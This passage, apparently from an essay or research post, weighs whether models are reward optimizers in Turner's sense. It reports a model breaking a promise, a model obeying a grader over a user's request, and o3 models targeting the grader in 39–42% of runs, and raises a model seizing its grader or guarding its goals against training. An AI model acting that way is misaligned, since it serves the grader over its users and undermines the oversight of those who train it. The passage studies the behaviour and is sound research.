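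Even so, the promise experiment does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the model that broke its promise gave up honesty but still finished the task. A transcript that the researchers selected comes closer to meeting it. A user asked for an odd number, but the model saw in the accompanying data that a grader would reward an even one, and it decided to satisfy the grader. In the researchers' tests for this behaviour, the o3 models took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs. That is frequent, but Turner's definition requires an agent to make such choices reliably.

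The measurement also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that follows its grader to keep training from changing its other goals. The two would differ once training ended, when only the first would still have a reason to secure the grader's approval. None of these experiments on beliefs offered the model control of the grader, so they show that some models do what they believe the grader rewards, but not whether those models would seize it.
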